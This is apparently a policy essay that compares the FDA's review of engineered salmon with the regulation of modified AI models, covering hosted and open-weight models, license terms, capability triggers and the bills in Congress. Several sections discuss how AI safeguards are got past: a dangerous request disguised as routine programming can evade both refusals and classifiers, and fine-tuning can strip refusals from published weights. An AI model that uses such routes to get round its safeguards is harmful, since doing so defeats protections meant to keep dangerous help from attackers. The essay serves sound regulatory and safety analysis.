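A law on modified models should therefore state whether "safe" covers harm to people who never use the model. Drug law left the equivalent question unclear, and one district court gave a partial answer after more than four years of litigation.

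### Containing a model on the developer's servers

A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, much as a salmon stays in a tank. A regulator could require a safety classifier, limit who may use the model, and make the developer report thefts of the weights within a day. It could also inspect the servers and their records. The developer decides whether customers may fine-tune the model, so customers cannot remove its refusals without permission.

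A hosted model is easier to withdraw than the salmon was. Anthropic shut off both of its models after Commerce's letter in June 2026, and Fable was available again less than three weeks later. Chhabria hesitated to revoke the salmon approval because the fish would have died. A judge or regulator could suspend a hosted model without destroying anything, although customers who relied on it would still suffer.

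Even if a hosted model's weights stay contained, its answers constantly go out to users, and those answers may help an attacker or let another company train a copy by distillation. The FDA recognized a similar problem at the hatchery, where wastewater could carry disease to wild fish even if no salmon escaped. Safeguards can also share a weakness, as the hatchery's barriers might. If a user disguises a dangerous request as routine programming, the same disguise might get past both the model's refusals and the classifier.

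By analogy with the 2020 ruling, a regulator should ask what a thief could do with a model's weights even if the developer has good evidence that theft is unlikely. This is particularly important if the developer plans to run the model at many more sites.

### After the weights are published

The FDA could treat the harm from escaped salmon as almost irrelevant because it multiplied that harm by a *P*(*E*) near zero. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, *P*(*E*) is 1, so the whole risk depends on *P*(*H*|*E*), the part of the calculation that the FDA left unfinished in 2015.

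Recall of a model has already failed at least once. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its LLaMA model. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights remained available. A fish farmer whose salmon escape also has to hope that they die at sea, but the fish can't be copied the way weights can.

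License terms help a little. Meta's licenses for later Llama models forbid certain uses, and a large company has reason to obey them, but an anonymous modifier does not. Some developers impose hardly any terms. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model in January 2025 under a license that lets anyone change and sell it.

The most promising condition would stay with the weights, as triploidy stays with the fish. Ordinary refusals are a poor candidate because fine-tuning can remove them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reported stronger safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues, 2024) found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat such protections.

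Leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start seems to last longer. O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, with no apparent loss of unrelated skills. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a request, so a search tool might undo much of the benefit. The method would probably work less well for cyberattacks, because the knowledge they require overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

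A standard like the FDA's 95 percent would be far too weak for a model's safeguards. A few fertile salmon might never reproduce, but one person who removes the safeguards can share the modified model with everyone. If 5,000 people each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of removing them, the chance that at least one would succeed would be more than 99 percent.

A regulator can still require tests before publication. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the company's gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model was weaker than OpenAI's o3, whose weights the company had not published, and in biology it was at most slightly ahead of other open models. This method comes much closer to measuring *P*(*H*|*E*) than an ordinary safety test does.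 But OpenAI tested its own product, and people who modify the model later may have better methods or more computing power.

| Condition | Salmon | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in limit | Triploidy, which a farmer cannot reverse | Refusals, which users may get around but cannot remove by themselves | Refusals are easy to remove; missing knowledge is harder to restore |
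| Confinement | Tanks and barriers open to inspection | Servers and classifiers open to inspection | None |
| Control over who has it | Eggs not for resale | Checks on customers, and closed accounts | License terms, mainly for companies that can be identified |
| Recall | Destroy the stock | Switch the model off | Stop distributing it, while existing copies remain |

Some conditions still work after a model is published if they apply to businesses. A regulator could require a company that sells access to a modified open model to run a classifier, as it could require of the original developer. It could also order large download sites to remove versions whose makers advertise that they removed the safeguards. These rules would reduce casual misuse but would do little to stop misuse by someone who already has a copy and runs it on private hardware.

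## What the drug pathway cost developers

Critics of the FDA usually blame its review for how long the salmon took to reach American customers. An essay from the Genetic Literacy Project, a website that supports genetic engineering, contrasts the salmon's review of "more than 20 years" with the five-month review of human insulin in 1982.

The comparison is unfair. The five months began when the insulin's maker filed a complete application, but the twenty years began in 1995, when AquaBounty's application opened a file on a fish the company still had to study.

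### How long the reviews took

From 1995 to 2009, AquaBounty ran its studies and sent the results to the FDA piece by piece. It is unclear how much of this time was due to the company and how much to the agency. The FDA approved the fish six years after receiving the last required study, and the first American sale came in 2021.

David calls the twenty-year figure misleading. Current and former FDA officials said in interviews that the regulatory process took eight to ten years, including the time the company needed to produce data. That estimate comes from the agency under criticism, and David doesn't use it consistently. A footnote in the same article refers to a "twenty-year regulatory odyssey". The six years after the last required study are probably the best measure of the FDA's own share of the time. That is still long, especially since five of those years came after the advisory committee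 met.

The FDA has fully approved two other engineered animals for food. Revivicor developed the GalSafe pig mainly to supply organs for transplants. The pig lacks alpha-gal, a sugar that makes some people allergic to red meat, so the company added food use to its application. Genus, a large British breeding company, developed a pig that resists the virus that causes porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome (PRRS).

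| | Salmon | GalSafe pig | PRRS-resistant pig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Founder fish made in 1989 | Pig produced by 2003 | Key paper published in 2016 |
| Regulatory process | Eight to ten years, according to FDA officials | Eight to ten years, according to FDA officials | About six years |
| FDA approval | November 2015 | December 2020 | April 2025 |
| Sale in the United States | From 2021 until the company stopped farming | Directly to consumers | Not yet on sale in May 2026 |

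David doubts that the FDA relaxed its standards for the third animal. Genus had more money and expertise than AquaBounty, and it could study the published record of the salmon's review. Three cases are too few to tell which of these mattered most.

### The import alert and the label

Most of the delay between the salmon's approval and its first American sale was not due to drug law. The FDA had decided that sellers did not have to label the fish as engineered, because it found no material difference between this salmon and other Atlantic salmon as food. Some members of Congress wanted a mandatory label, including Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, a state with a large wild salmon fishery. In December 2015, a month after the approval, Congress passed a spending law that barred the FDA from letting the fish into the food supply until it had published labeling guidelines. The FDA issued its import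 alert in January 2016.

Congress then made the Department of Agriculture responsible for labeling engineered food, and the department published its rule in December 2018. The FDA decided that this rule met Congress's demand and lifted the alert in March 2019. The rule lets sellers use a QR code instead of words on the package, which Friends of the Earth criticizes as a barrier for shoppers.

The dispute kept the eggs out of the United States for more than three years, and the fish then needed about a year and a half to grow. Canada, where the legislature's budget involved no such dispute, allowed sales first.

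The sale of the PRRS-resistant pig is delayed for a different reason. American farmers export a lot of pork, so they could lose customers if they raised a pig that other countries had not accepted. Genus' *Preliminary results for the year ended 30 June 2025* (2025) lists Mexico, Canada and Japan as the markets whose approval the company needs before it can sell the pig in the United States. Canada approved the edit on 23 January 2026, according to Genus (2026).

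### Fees and Genus's accounts

The FDA charges companies for reviewing animal drugs. These are the rates for the fiscal years that began in October 2025 and October 2026, from FDA's *Animal Drug User Fee Act (ADUFA)* and the agency's July announcement, FDA (2026):

| Fee | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Application | $708,863 | $621,692 |
| Supplement that needs safety or effectiveness data | $354,431 | $310,846 |
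| Production site, per year | $200,000 | $215,520 |
| Product, per year | $13,463 | $12,294 |
| Sponsor (the company itself), per year | $165,441 | $145,476 |

At the 2027 rates, paying the sponsor fee for six years and the application fee once would cost a company about $1.5 million. After approval, it would pay about $373,000 a year in fees for one product from one site.

These fees can't explain much of the salmon's history. Congress introduced them in 2003, eight years after AquaBounty opened its file. The FDA can also waive or reduce them for small businesses and for minor species, a group that includes all fish.

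Eric Hallerman, a fish geneticist at Virginia Tech, told David that analyzing the composition of salmon as food might cost from tens of thousands of dollars to a couple of hundred thousand. Testing cattle is more expensive, because a developer might have to raise and slaughter forty animals and could not sell the meat.

Of the three companies, only Genus has spending that is easy to follow, and even its figures differ between sources. David cites £13.7 million a year for gene editing in fiscal 2023 and 2024. Genus's later results show £6.3 million for gene-editing research in fiscal 2024 and £4.3 million in fiscal 2025. The figures may cover different things, because the company books the costs of bringing the pig to market in its pig division. Genus's *Our strategic framework* reports that those costs have risen since fiscal 2023.

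No published figure separates the cost of satisfying the FDA from Genus's other spending on the pig. Genus also paid for efforts to persuade farmers and food companies to accept the pig, and it spent more on these in fiscal 2025 than the year before. David infers that most of the spending was for regulation, since the technology already existed in 2016, but the accounts don't support such a firm conclusion.

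Genus could afford the cost, whatever the exact amount. The £4.3 million it spent on gene-editing research was 0.6 percent of its revenue and about an eighth of what its pig division spent on product development. The FDA's approval of the pig also triggered a payment from a Chinese partner, worth £3.7 million net. In 2026 the company announced a £60 million share buyback, according to AJ Bell's *Genus lifts dividend, starts GBP60 million share buyback as profit up*.

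### Ten interviews

David interviewed ten people, mostly in early 2024. Three were academics who work on engineered animals. Three came from industry: Clint Nesbitt of Genus, Tad Sonstegard of Acceligen (the company behind the slick cattle), and Mark Walton, formerly of AquaBounty. The others were two FDA officials, former FDA official Larisa Rudenko, and Diane Wray-Cahen, then at the Department of Agriculture.

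The FDA reviews each part of an application as it arrives, and its comments on one part can change what it asks for in the next, so a company can't know at the start how long the process will take or what it will cost. Wray-Cahen said that breeding companies don't want to spend money with that uncertainty. The FDA officials answered that a fixed list of requirements would not help developers, because each product raises different risks.

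Several interviewees complained most about the search for unintended mutations. Alison Van Eenennaam, the animal geneticist, said she could not tell whether she or nature had caused a given mutation. The FDA officials replied that the odds can often settle this. An animal has between 5 and 50 new natural mutations in a genome of about 3 billion DNA letters. If a laboratory finds a mutation within a particular stretch of 100 letters where the editing tool was likely to cut by mistake, the chance that a natural mutation landed there is at most about

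50 × 100 / 3,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 600,000.

In that case, the editing tool is much more likely to have caused the mutation. But knowing the likely source doesn't show whether the mutation is harmful, which is the part developers find expensive to determine.

Because the construct is legally a drug, the FDA inspects the places where the animals live as drug manufacturing sites. Walton found it strange to "take a barn and call it a drug manufacturing facility". David worries that an inspector might object to rust on a ceiling, which would matter in a pill factory but not on a fish farm, though David reports no case of this happening. For the salmon, inspectors also checked the barriers against escape.

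Breeders try to improve each generation, which conflicts with the FDA's demand for evidence that the altered animals stay the same. Wray-Cahen said that a developer who holds a line steady during the studies falls behind everyone else. Genus reports that its pig breeding added $4.15 of "genetic profit gain" in fiscal 2025, presumably per pig. At that rate, a line held steady for a six-year review would fall about $25 per pig behind.

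The actual loss is probably smaller. The FDA allows many crosses between an approved animal and another line without a new approval, whereas David suggests that such crosses could count against the animal. The complaint is strongest for the period of the studies.

Sonstegard traveled the country to promote Acceligen's animals and found that breeders mostly liked the idea but investors did not. Investors most often cited the FDA as their reason. Individual backers paid for the data on the slick cattle. After the FDA allowed those cattle onto the market in 2022, more investors got in touch, but venture capital firms still generally did not invest.

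University laboratories generally have to burn, bury or compost their experimental animals. They can apply to sell the meat, but Van Eenennaam found it cheaper to burn the animals than to meet the FDA's conditions. She said she could afford "either a grad student or an incinerated cow", and she was considering closing her laboratory. Two of her colleagues at the University of California, Davis, had engineered goats whose milk might help children with severe diarrhea. They found no company willing to take the goats through the American process and moved the work to Brazil.

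Acceligen deliberately picks traits that the FDA is likely to allow without full approval, such as hornlessness, which already occurs naturally in some cattle. It takes other projects to Brazil and Argentina.

This last finding is the most convincing, because Sonstegard described the company's own decisions. A regulator may want developers to prefer changes that people already understand, so the result isn't necessarily bad. But the lighter route depends on resemblance to nature, so it can also steer a company away from a safe and useful trait that no breed has.

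### The limits of the interviews and the FDA's reply

Ten people are too few to measure anything, and most of them had a stake. The developers would gain from lighter rules, and the FDA officials were defending their own agency. David heard investors' reasons secondhand, from a company that had failed to get their money. He interviewed no retailers, farmers or critics of genetic engineering, and he had no comparison group, such as similar companies that faced a different regulator. David acknowledges that other stages of development may also hold the industry back.

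The published literature gives less independent support than it seems to. *Global regulatory policies for animal biotechnology*, a 2024 review by Wray-Cahen, Hallerman and Tizard, largely blames the cost of regulation for engineered animals' failure to reach ordinary farmers. But two of its three authors are among the ten people David interviewed.

An FDA official told David that the agency was not sitting on a pile of applications, because "there are not a lot" of them. David replies that one should expect few applications if the rules discourage people from applying. That is a fair answer, but there would also be few applications if farmers and shoppers didn't want the animals. It would help to know how many developers opened a file and gave up. The Genetic Literacy Project complains that the FDA has never reported how many altered animals it has under review.

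Engineered plants are the closest comparison within the United States. Developers first made the Flavr Savr tomato in 1987 and began selling it in 1994. Wray-Cahen and colleagues count 80 FDA food-safety decisions on engineered plants from 1994 to 1999. Researchers made the salmon's founder in 1989, only two years after the first Flavr Savr tomato. The contrast suggests that the lighter process for plants mattered, but plants are also cheaper to breed in large numbers, and big seed companies were ready to sell them.

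### Why the salmon failed commercially

The review cost AquaBounty years of income, but the company had other problems that a faster review would not have removed.

Whole Foods, Trader Joe's and Kroger had all indicated before the approval that they did not plan to sell the fish. Their decisions probably reflected the public distrust evident in the comments the FDA received. Opponents organized many of those comments, so they are a poor measure of what people will buy, but a supermarket has little reason to risk a boycott over one kind of salmon.

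Litigation seems to have mattered less. The court left the approval in place in 2020, so the company could keep selling the salmon. Investors still faced the possibility that a later ruling would overturn the approval.

AquaBounty said it closed because it lacked cash. It had started building a much larger farm in Ohio in 2022 but stopped in 2023, after the estimated cost rose sharply. Its existing farms were small, and growing salmon in tanks on land usually costs more than growing them in ocean pens. The approval is partly responsible for that higher cost, because it ruled out pens. But the company itself had planned to farm on land, and companies that farm ordinary salmon on land have also struggled with high costs.

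A quicker approval might have helped AquaBounty by giving it income before it needed so much capital. The company might also have failed in the same way, only sooner. The Flavr Savr tomato got through regulation much more easily but was off the market within a few years.

The slick cattle are further evidence that approval is not the only obstacle. They skipped the full process in 2022, yet Friends of the Earth wrote in May 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was selling products from them. David points out that regulation might still be to blame, because an animal allowed through enforcement discretion must carry a label calling the alteration an unapproved drug. That could put off both foreign buyers and shoppers.

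### What happened in Argentina

Since 2015 Argentina has treated some gene-edited products like conventionally bred ones. Wray-Cahen told David that large companies had received 90 percent of the country's initial approvals, none of them for animals. After the change, 25 percent of applications were for animals, and only 10 percent came from large companies. Large companies did not submit fewer applications than before, so the growth came from small companies and universities.

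This is the best evidence that lighter rules attract smaller developers, but the change in percentages is suspiciously large. Suppose large companies received 9 of the first 10 approvals and later filed 9 applications. If those 9 were 10 percent of the total, there were 90 applications, and the number from everyone else had risen from 1 to 81. A jump that large suggests that the two figures are not comparable. The earlier one counts approvals and the later one counts applications, some of which may only have been requests to find out whether a product needed full review.

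Gene editing with CRISPR also became cheap and common in the same years, so small laboratories would probably have started more projects even under the old rules. Nor does an application guarantee that a product will reach the market. As of 2024, Wray-Cahen and colleagues found only four engineered animals that had reached commercial sale anywhere in the world, all of them fast-growing fish sold on a limited scale.

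Argentina's experience makes David's argument more plausible, especially the part about who applies. It does not show how many more engineered animals Americans would be eating if the FDA had regulated them under a different law.

### What carries over to AI

The most reliable inference is that fixed costs burden small developers more than large ones. The yearly FDA fees for one product from one site, about $373,000, would be 0.04 percent of Genus's revenue but 37 percent of the revenue of a company with $1 million in sales. A similar charge for each modified AI model would hardly affect the largest developers, but it could drive out a small company that fine-tunes models for hospitals. Waivers would reduce the fees, but not the cost of tests or the difficulty of raising money during a review of unknown length.

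The length of reviews is also a problem, since developers replace models within months. Even the review of AquaBounty's request to add the Indiana farm took four months. If an approval named the base model, a company that had fine-tuned it would be tied to that model, much as AquaBounty was tied to its breeding line. Each time a better base model came out, the company would have to choose between keeping the approved old version and going through a new review.

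AI developers would also look for a lighter regulatory route, as Acceligen did. They could move abroad more easily, because they can send a file of weights to another country in an afternoon. A regulator could limit this by applying its rules to any model sold in its market, wherever the developer modified it.

But the leading AI developers could more easily afford a review, because they have far more revenue than any animal breeding company. Testing is also much faster, because models don't have to grow up or breed. Much of the salmon's timetable was due to biology and slow decisions, and an AI regulator would face only the slow decisions. It could reduce those delays by publishing its list of tests in advance and setting itself a deadline.

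The possible harm is larger too. A review is worth its cost *C*, including the benefits lost through delay, if

*q* × *H* > *C*,

where *H* is the damage from a disaster and *q* is how much the review lowers its probability. Suppose a review costs $50 million in total. If the disaster would do $10 billion of damage, the review pays for itself by lowering the probability by more than half a percentage point. If the worst outcome would do $10 million of damage, no review at that price could be worthwhile. These numbers are invented, and for a frontier model nobody knows *q* or *H* with any confidence. Still, they show why a burden that was too heavy for a fast-growing fish could be reasonable for a model that helps people attack hospitals, and far too heavy for one that somebody has fine-tuned to write poetry.

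## Alternatives to applying an old law to a new product

David and the NSCEB both criticize the drug pathway, but neither wants engineered animals sold without any oversight. NSCEB's *Modernizing Animal Biotechnology Regulation* (2026) reports developers' claim that no other country regulates such animals as drugs. The alternatives differ mainly in how they assign an animal to a regulator, and most could be rewritten as rules for modified AI models.

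### The dispute between the FDA and the Department of Agriculture

In December 2020 the Department of Agriculture, which already inspected meat and enforced an animal health law, proposed to take over the review of engineered livestock and poultry from the FDA. In January 2021, days before a new president took office, the Secretary of Agriculture signed a memorandum with the FDA's parent department. The memorandum would have put Agriculture in charge of most engineered farm animals, from first review through slaughter. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, did not sign it and said publicly that the agency did not support it.

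The Department of Agriculture never wrote the planned rule, partly because it and the FDA still disagreed about who was responsible for what. In 2017 and again in 2021, members of Congress from both parties asked the two agencies to find a coordinated approach, but the NSCEB reports little progress. In 2024 the agencies signed an agreement that kept the FDA in charge.

The transfer would not have helped AquaBounty, because it did not cover salmon. It was also legally weak, because a memorandum can divide work between agencies but can't amend a statute. If a construct is a drug, the law requires FDA approval whichever agency does the review, though the FDA can choose not to enforce that requirement.

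The equivalent rule for AI would name one lead agency for all modified models. The Commerce Department is an obvious candidate, since it already tests models and has applied export controls to them. But the FDA would keep its authority over any model that a company sells for diagnosis. The two agencies could sign an agreement about such models, but it might not outlast a change of administration, and only Congress could settle which agency is responsible.

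### The Commission's division of labor

Under the NSCEB's plan, two agencies would review an engineered salmon. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, would assess the health of the fish and its environmental effects. The FDA would assess food safety, using its authority over food rather than its authority over drugs. The agencies already divide the review of engineered plants in much the same way. The paper proposes no check on whether the fish grows faster, which farmers could probably find out for themselves.

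Both agencies would exempt "traits that could have been achieved with conventional breeding". The FDA's existing exemption of this kind depends on the DNA, so it excludes genes from other species. If the new exemption depended only on the trait, AquaBounty could have argued that its fish needed no extra review from either agency, because breeders have produced fast-growing salmon by selection alone. Congress would have to specify whether the exemption depends on the trait or the DNA.

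The Commission also wants Congress to clarify that APHIS's authority covers fish and noncontagious conditions that affect an animal's productivity. The animal health statute is mainly about pests and disease, so without the clarification, APHIS would be stretching it to cover a growth gene, much as the FDA stretched a law about drugs.

David is wary of involving more agencies and cites meat grown from animal cells as a warning. The FDA oversees the early stages of production, and the Department of Agriculture takes over once there is tissue to harvest. Some scholars consider this division needlessly complicated. The Commission's split seems easier to manage, because the two agencies would answer different questions and could work at the same time, without having to decide when one's job ends and the other's begins.

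Some animals have two purposes, such as pigs that could provide both organs for transplants and meat. The Commission wants the lead agency for such animals to be chosen by objective criteria, and suggests projected market share, the intended scale of use or the main claims made for the product. A regulator could apply the same criteria to a modified model, but they might conflict. Suppose a company earns 80 percent of a fine-tuned model's revenue from programmers but advertises it mostly as an aid to diagnosis. Commerce would lead if market share decided the matter, but the FDA would lead if the advertised use did, so a workable rule would have to rank the criteria in advance.

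The overlap can be severe. One engineered insect may fall under the FDA's drug law, the FDA's food law, two statutes that APHIS enforces and the pesticide law of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Commission would assign insects for pest control to the EPA, which developers consider the most expert agency. Assigning products by purpose works for an insect with only one purpose, but less well for a general-purpose model that may have thousands.

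### Argentina's early ruling

Since 2015 Argentina has decided case by case whether a gene-edited product counts as a genetically modified organism (GMO). The test is whether the final product contains a new combination of genetic material. If it does, the product needs a biosafety evaluation for research and contained production, and an environmental assessment before commercial release. If it doesn't, Argentina treats it like a product of ordinary breeding. David notes that developers can therefore estimate their costs while still designing the product.

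AquaBounty's salmon would count as a GMO because it carries DNA from other species. Brazil, which has a similar system, put the salmon through its full GMO process and approved it in 2021. To get a lighter ruling in Brazil, a developer must also show that the product has no significant unintended effects, and the usual agency for that kind of product must still approve it.

David's main objection is that the origin of the DNA is a poor guide to risk. For example, Argentina and Brazil both ruled that a tilapia with a disabled myostatin gene, which normally limits muscle growth, was not a GMO. The tilapia grows faster and uses feed more efficiently. It skips GMO review because its developers switched a gene off, while another fast-growing fish gets the full review because its developers added one. Either fish could compete with wild ones if it escaped. David also dislikes the sharp divide between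 a heavy review and almost none, and would keep some monitoring and basic health checks for low-risk animals.

For AI, a modifier could describe the base model, the training material and the purpose, and ask the regulator whether the result would need a full review. A small company would get an answer before spending much money. But someone editing a genome usually knows in advance which DNA will change, while a modifier learns what a fine-tune does only by training and testing the model. The early ruling would therefore have to be provisional, and the regulator would confirm or reverse it after a short set of tests on the finished model.

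The regulator could safely exempt a few types of change. According to Wray-Cahen and colleagues, Argentina does not count an animal as a GMO if it had an engineered ancestor but did not inherit the added DNA. The nearest AI equivalent is a model whose owner has detached an adapter. The owner can use a hash to prove that the weights are the original ones again.

### Canada's test of novelty

Canada regulates products based on whether they are new, regardless of how they were made. As Wray-Cahen and colleagues explain, food from a genetically modified animal counts as novel if the animal has a characteristic it didn't have before, lacks one it used to have, or has one outside the expected range. The wider system can also apply to conventional breeding, so in principle a breeder whose salmon grew far outside the expected range could face a review too. This avoids the FDA's awkward distinction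 between bred and engineered fish.

Canada reviewed AquaBounty's salmon under this system. It issued its environmental decision in 2013 and cleared the fish as food in 2016, the year after the FDA's approval. The whole review did not finish sooner under the different trigger, but Canadians could buy the fish first because the American import alert delayed sales in the United States.

The three conditions translate surprisingly well into a capability trigger for models:

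- **A new characteristic.** The modified model can do something dangerous that the original could not, such as plan an attack on a computer network without help.
- **A lost characteristic.** The model no longer refuses requests that the original refused.
- **A characteristic outside the expected range.** The model scores well above comparable models on a test of a dangerous skill.

Suppose the models a regulator has already reviewed can each break into 3 to 12 of 100 test networks. A fine-tuned model that breaks into 40 is outside that range and needs a review, however little computing power the fine-tuning took. A version that only writes better poetry would probably stay within the range.

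The range would change over time, however. Health Canada once required a safety assessment for food treated with high pressure to kill microbes and dropped the requirement in 2013, after ten years of such assessments. Regulators can reasonably stop treating something as novel after a long record of safe use, but not just because several models share a dangerous skill.

### A dedicated statute

David considers expanding the FDA's use of enforcement discretion, but prefers a new statute with several levels of oversight. Expanded discretion would still subject some animals to full approval and others to almost no oversight, and the FDA could change its policy at any time. Because the drug law does not mention gene editing, the agency had to issue new draft guidance when techniques such as CRISPR arrived. David expects this to happen again with each new technique. Congress could also cover engineered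 animals, engineered plants and clones together, so that similar risks got similar treatment.

Countries with special GMO laws have had less encouraging results. Argentina created its GMO framework in 1991 but did not make its rules suitable for assessing engineered animals until 2017. The European Union's law covers engineered animals, and its food safety authority has written guidance for them, but as of 2024 the authority had received no applications for any. The United States and Canada, the first two countries to approve AquaBounty's salmon, both chose to rely on existing laws, though Canada had written its 1999 environmental statute with engineered animals in mind. Low demand may explain some of this, but a dedicated statute doesn't guarantee a usable pathway.

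For AI, a statute could state which modifications it covers, who decides and how long the decision may take. After the Fable episode, Londoño wants Congress to write one that is limited to significant risks and places firm checks on the regulator. A lasting definition of the modifications is hard to write, because one based on how developers train models today might be out of date within a year.

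### Regulating developers instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives an example of how quickly a definition can become outdated. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Shortly after the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power while answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold but beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming.

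One proposal would regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models. Its sample wording would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. A company's spending changes less often than its technology and is easier for legislators to understand.

Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast drugs with banking. A regulator can review a drug as a separate product because the drug changes little once it is on the market. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank manages them badly, so regulators supervise the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's products, because its safety depends on what the company keeps doing. On this view, the salmon case is a poor model for AI regulation, although the FDA did supervise AquaBounty's farms as well as the salmon's genetic construct.

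Their approach also covers dangers that no review of a single model would reveal. One company might own a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with extensive knowledge of them. Each might pass its own review, but together they could be dangerous. A company could also let a spy steal an important training method, a risk that has nothing to do with the properties of any model.

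Ball and Ramakrishnan would require a covered company to report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its models. Between reports, the company would have to disclose any major decision likely to increase capabilities substantially or add a serious risk, whether it called the change a release, an update or something else. The best argument for this approach is that it avoids the question of when a modified model is new. Under a law that applies to each new model, somebody has to decide whether a fine-tune, a combination of two models or a new set of tools counts as one.

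That solves the problem of definition, but someone, usually the company, would still have to judge what counts as "major". Even so, a dispute about whether a change is dangerous is more useful than one about whether it makes a model new.

The approach fails when the person who modifies the model is not a large developer. A fine-tune that takes 3 × 10²² operations would need about 21,000 chip-hours and cost about $42,000, if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. The $1 billion threshold is roughly 24,000 times that amount. A company that downloads a model's weights and trains the model to attack networks would be far outside the law. A threshold based on size would also have missed AquaBounty, a small company whose product worried many people.

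Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for regulating models well behind the frontier if dangerous abilities spread to them. Strict limits on who may possess or use those models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure and argue that the largest developers would still need special rules.

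A law that covers only large developers can still reduce the danger from small companies that modify their models, if it requires the developers to run worst-case tests before publishing a model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But companies too small to be covered would not have to test the models they publish.

The following table applies three of these designs to the same modifications.

| Modification | Early ruling on the planned change | Capability trigger | Regulation of large developers |
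|---|---|---|---|
| A small company fine-tunes a model to write poetry | Quick exemption | No review, unless tests find something unexpected | Not covered |
| A small company fine-tunes a model to break into networks | Full review, if the ruling considers the training material | Full review | Not covered |
| A large developer switches off a safety classifier | Depends on whether the rule counts safeguards | Review, because the service has lost a protective characteristic | The developer must report a major decision |
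| An anonymous person removes the refusals from published weights | Review required, but nobody asks for it | Review required, but nobody runs the tests | Not covered, though the original developer may have had to test for this |

### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had several serious bills on frontier AI but had passed none. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "substantial modification" among the defined terms. The draft would have given CAISI, the testing group in the Commerce Department, a legal basis and $100 million a year for three years. It would also have blocked, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at AI model development.

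In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill based on it, the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text as introduced, goes some way toward saying who classifies a modified model:

1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial modification".
2. Each large developer would publish the process by which it decides whether its own model has been substantially modified.
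3. If the answer is yes, the developer would publish a report on the model's risks before or at the time it deploys the new version.

So Commerce would write the test and the developer would apply it. This is stricter than California's law, which lets large developers write the test themselves. But the developer would file a report rather than request permission, and the sponsors' summary describes no way to ask Commerce for a ruling in advance.

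The bill defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are adding a feature, releasing the weights and letting customers fine-tune the model. The definition covers changes that a comparison of weights would miss. It also puts the duty on the original developer, who would have to consider what customers might do with fine-tuning before offering it. But the definition is partly circular, since a change counts only if it makes a risk assessment necessary. It also leaves unclear how the bill would treat new weights deployed exactly as the old ones were, though Commerce might call that a new model.

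The bill is even less clear about downstream modifiers. It defines a "frontier developer" as an entity that has trained a frontier model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning. On the more natural reading, a small company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model has not trained one itself, because it supplied only a tiny part of the computing power. But one could argue that it has, because the combined total is above the threshold. Congress could resolve the ambiguity by adding a sentence to the bill.

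The heavier duties depend on a company's size, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. A company counts as a large developer if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Companies in the highest tier, where those thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion, would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess how they handle catastrophic risks.

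The July bill would also replace improvised restrictions like the one on Fable. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a quick hearing and then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. This process is much fairer than a private letter. But the power applies to frontier developers, so on the narrower reading it would not reach a small company that had modified a published model.

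*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July text gives the new Under Secretary no budget and no special power to hire experts. The office would have to write several sets of rules within 180 days, including the criteria for modified models. It could raise the computing threshold but never lower it, which is a serious flaw if developers learn to produce dangerous abilities with less computing power.

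The proposals had become stronger by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under such a law, a modified version that counted as a new model could need its own approval before anyone released it.

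### The case for using old law anyway

Congress may not pass any of these bills soon. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to President Trump's opposition to regulation.

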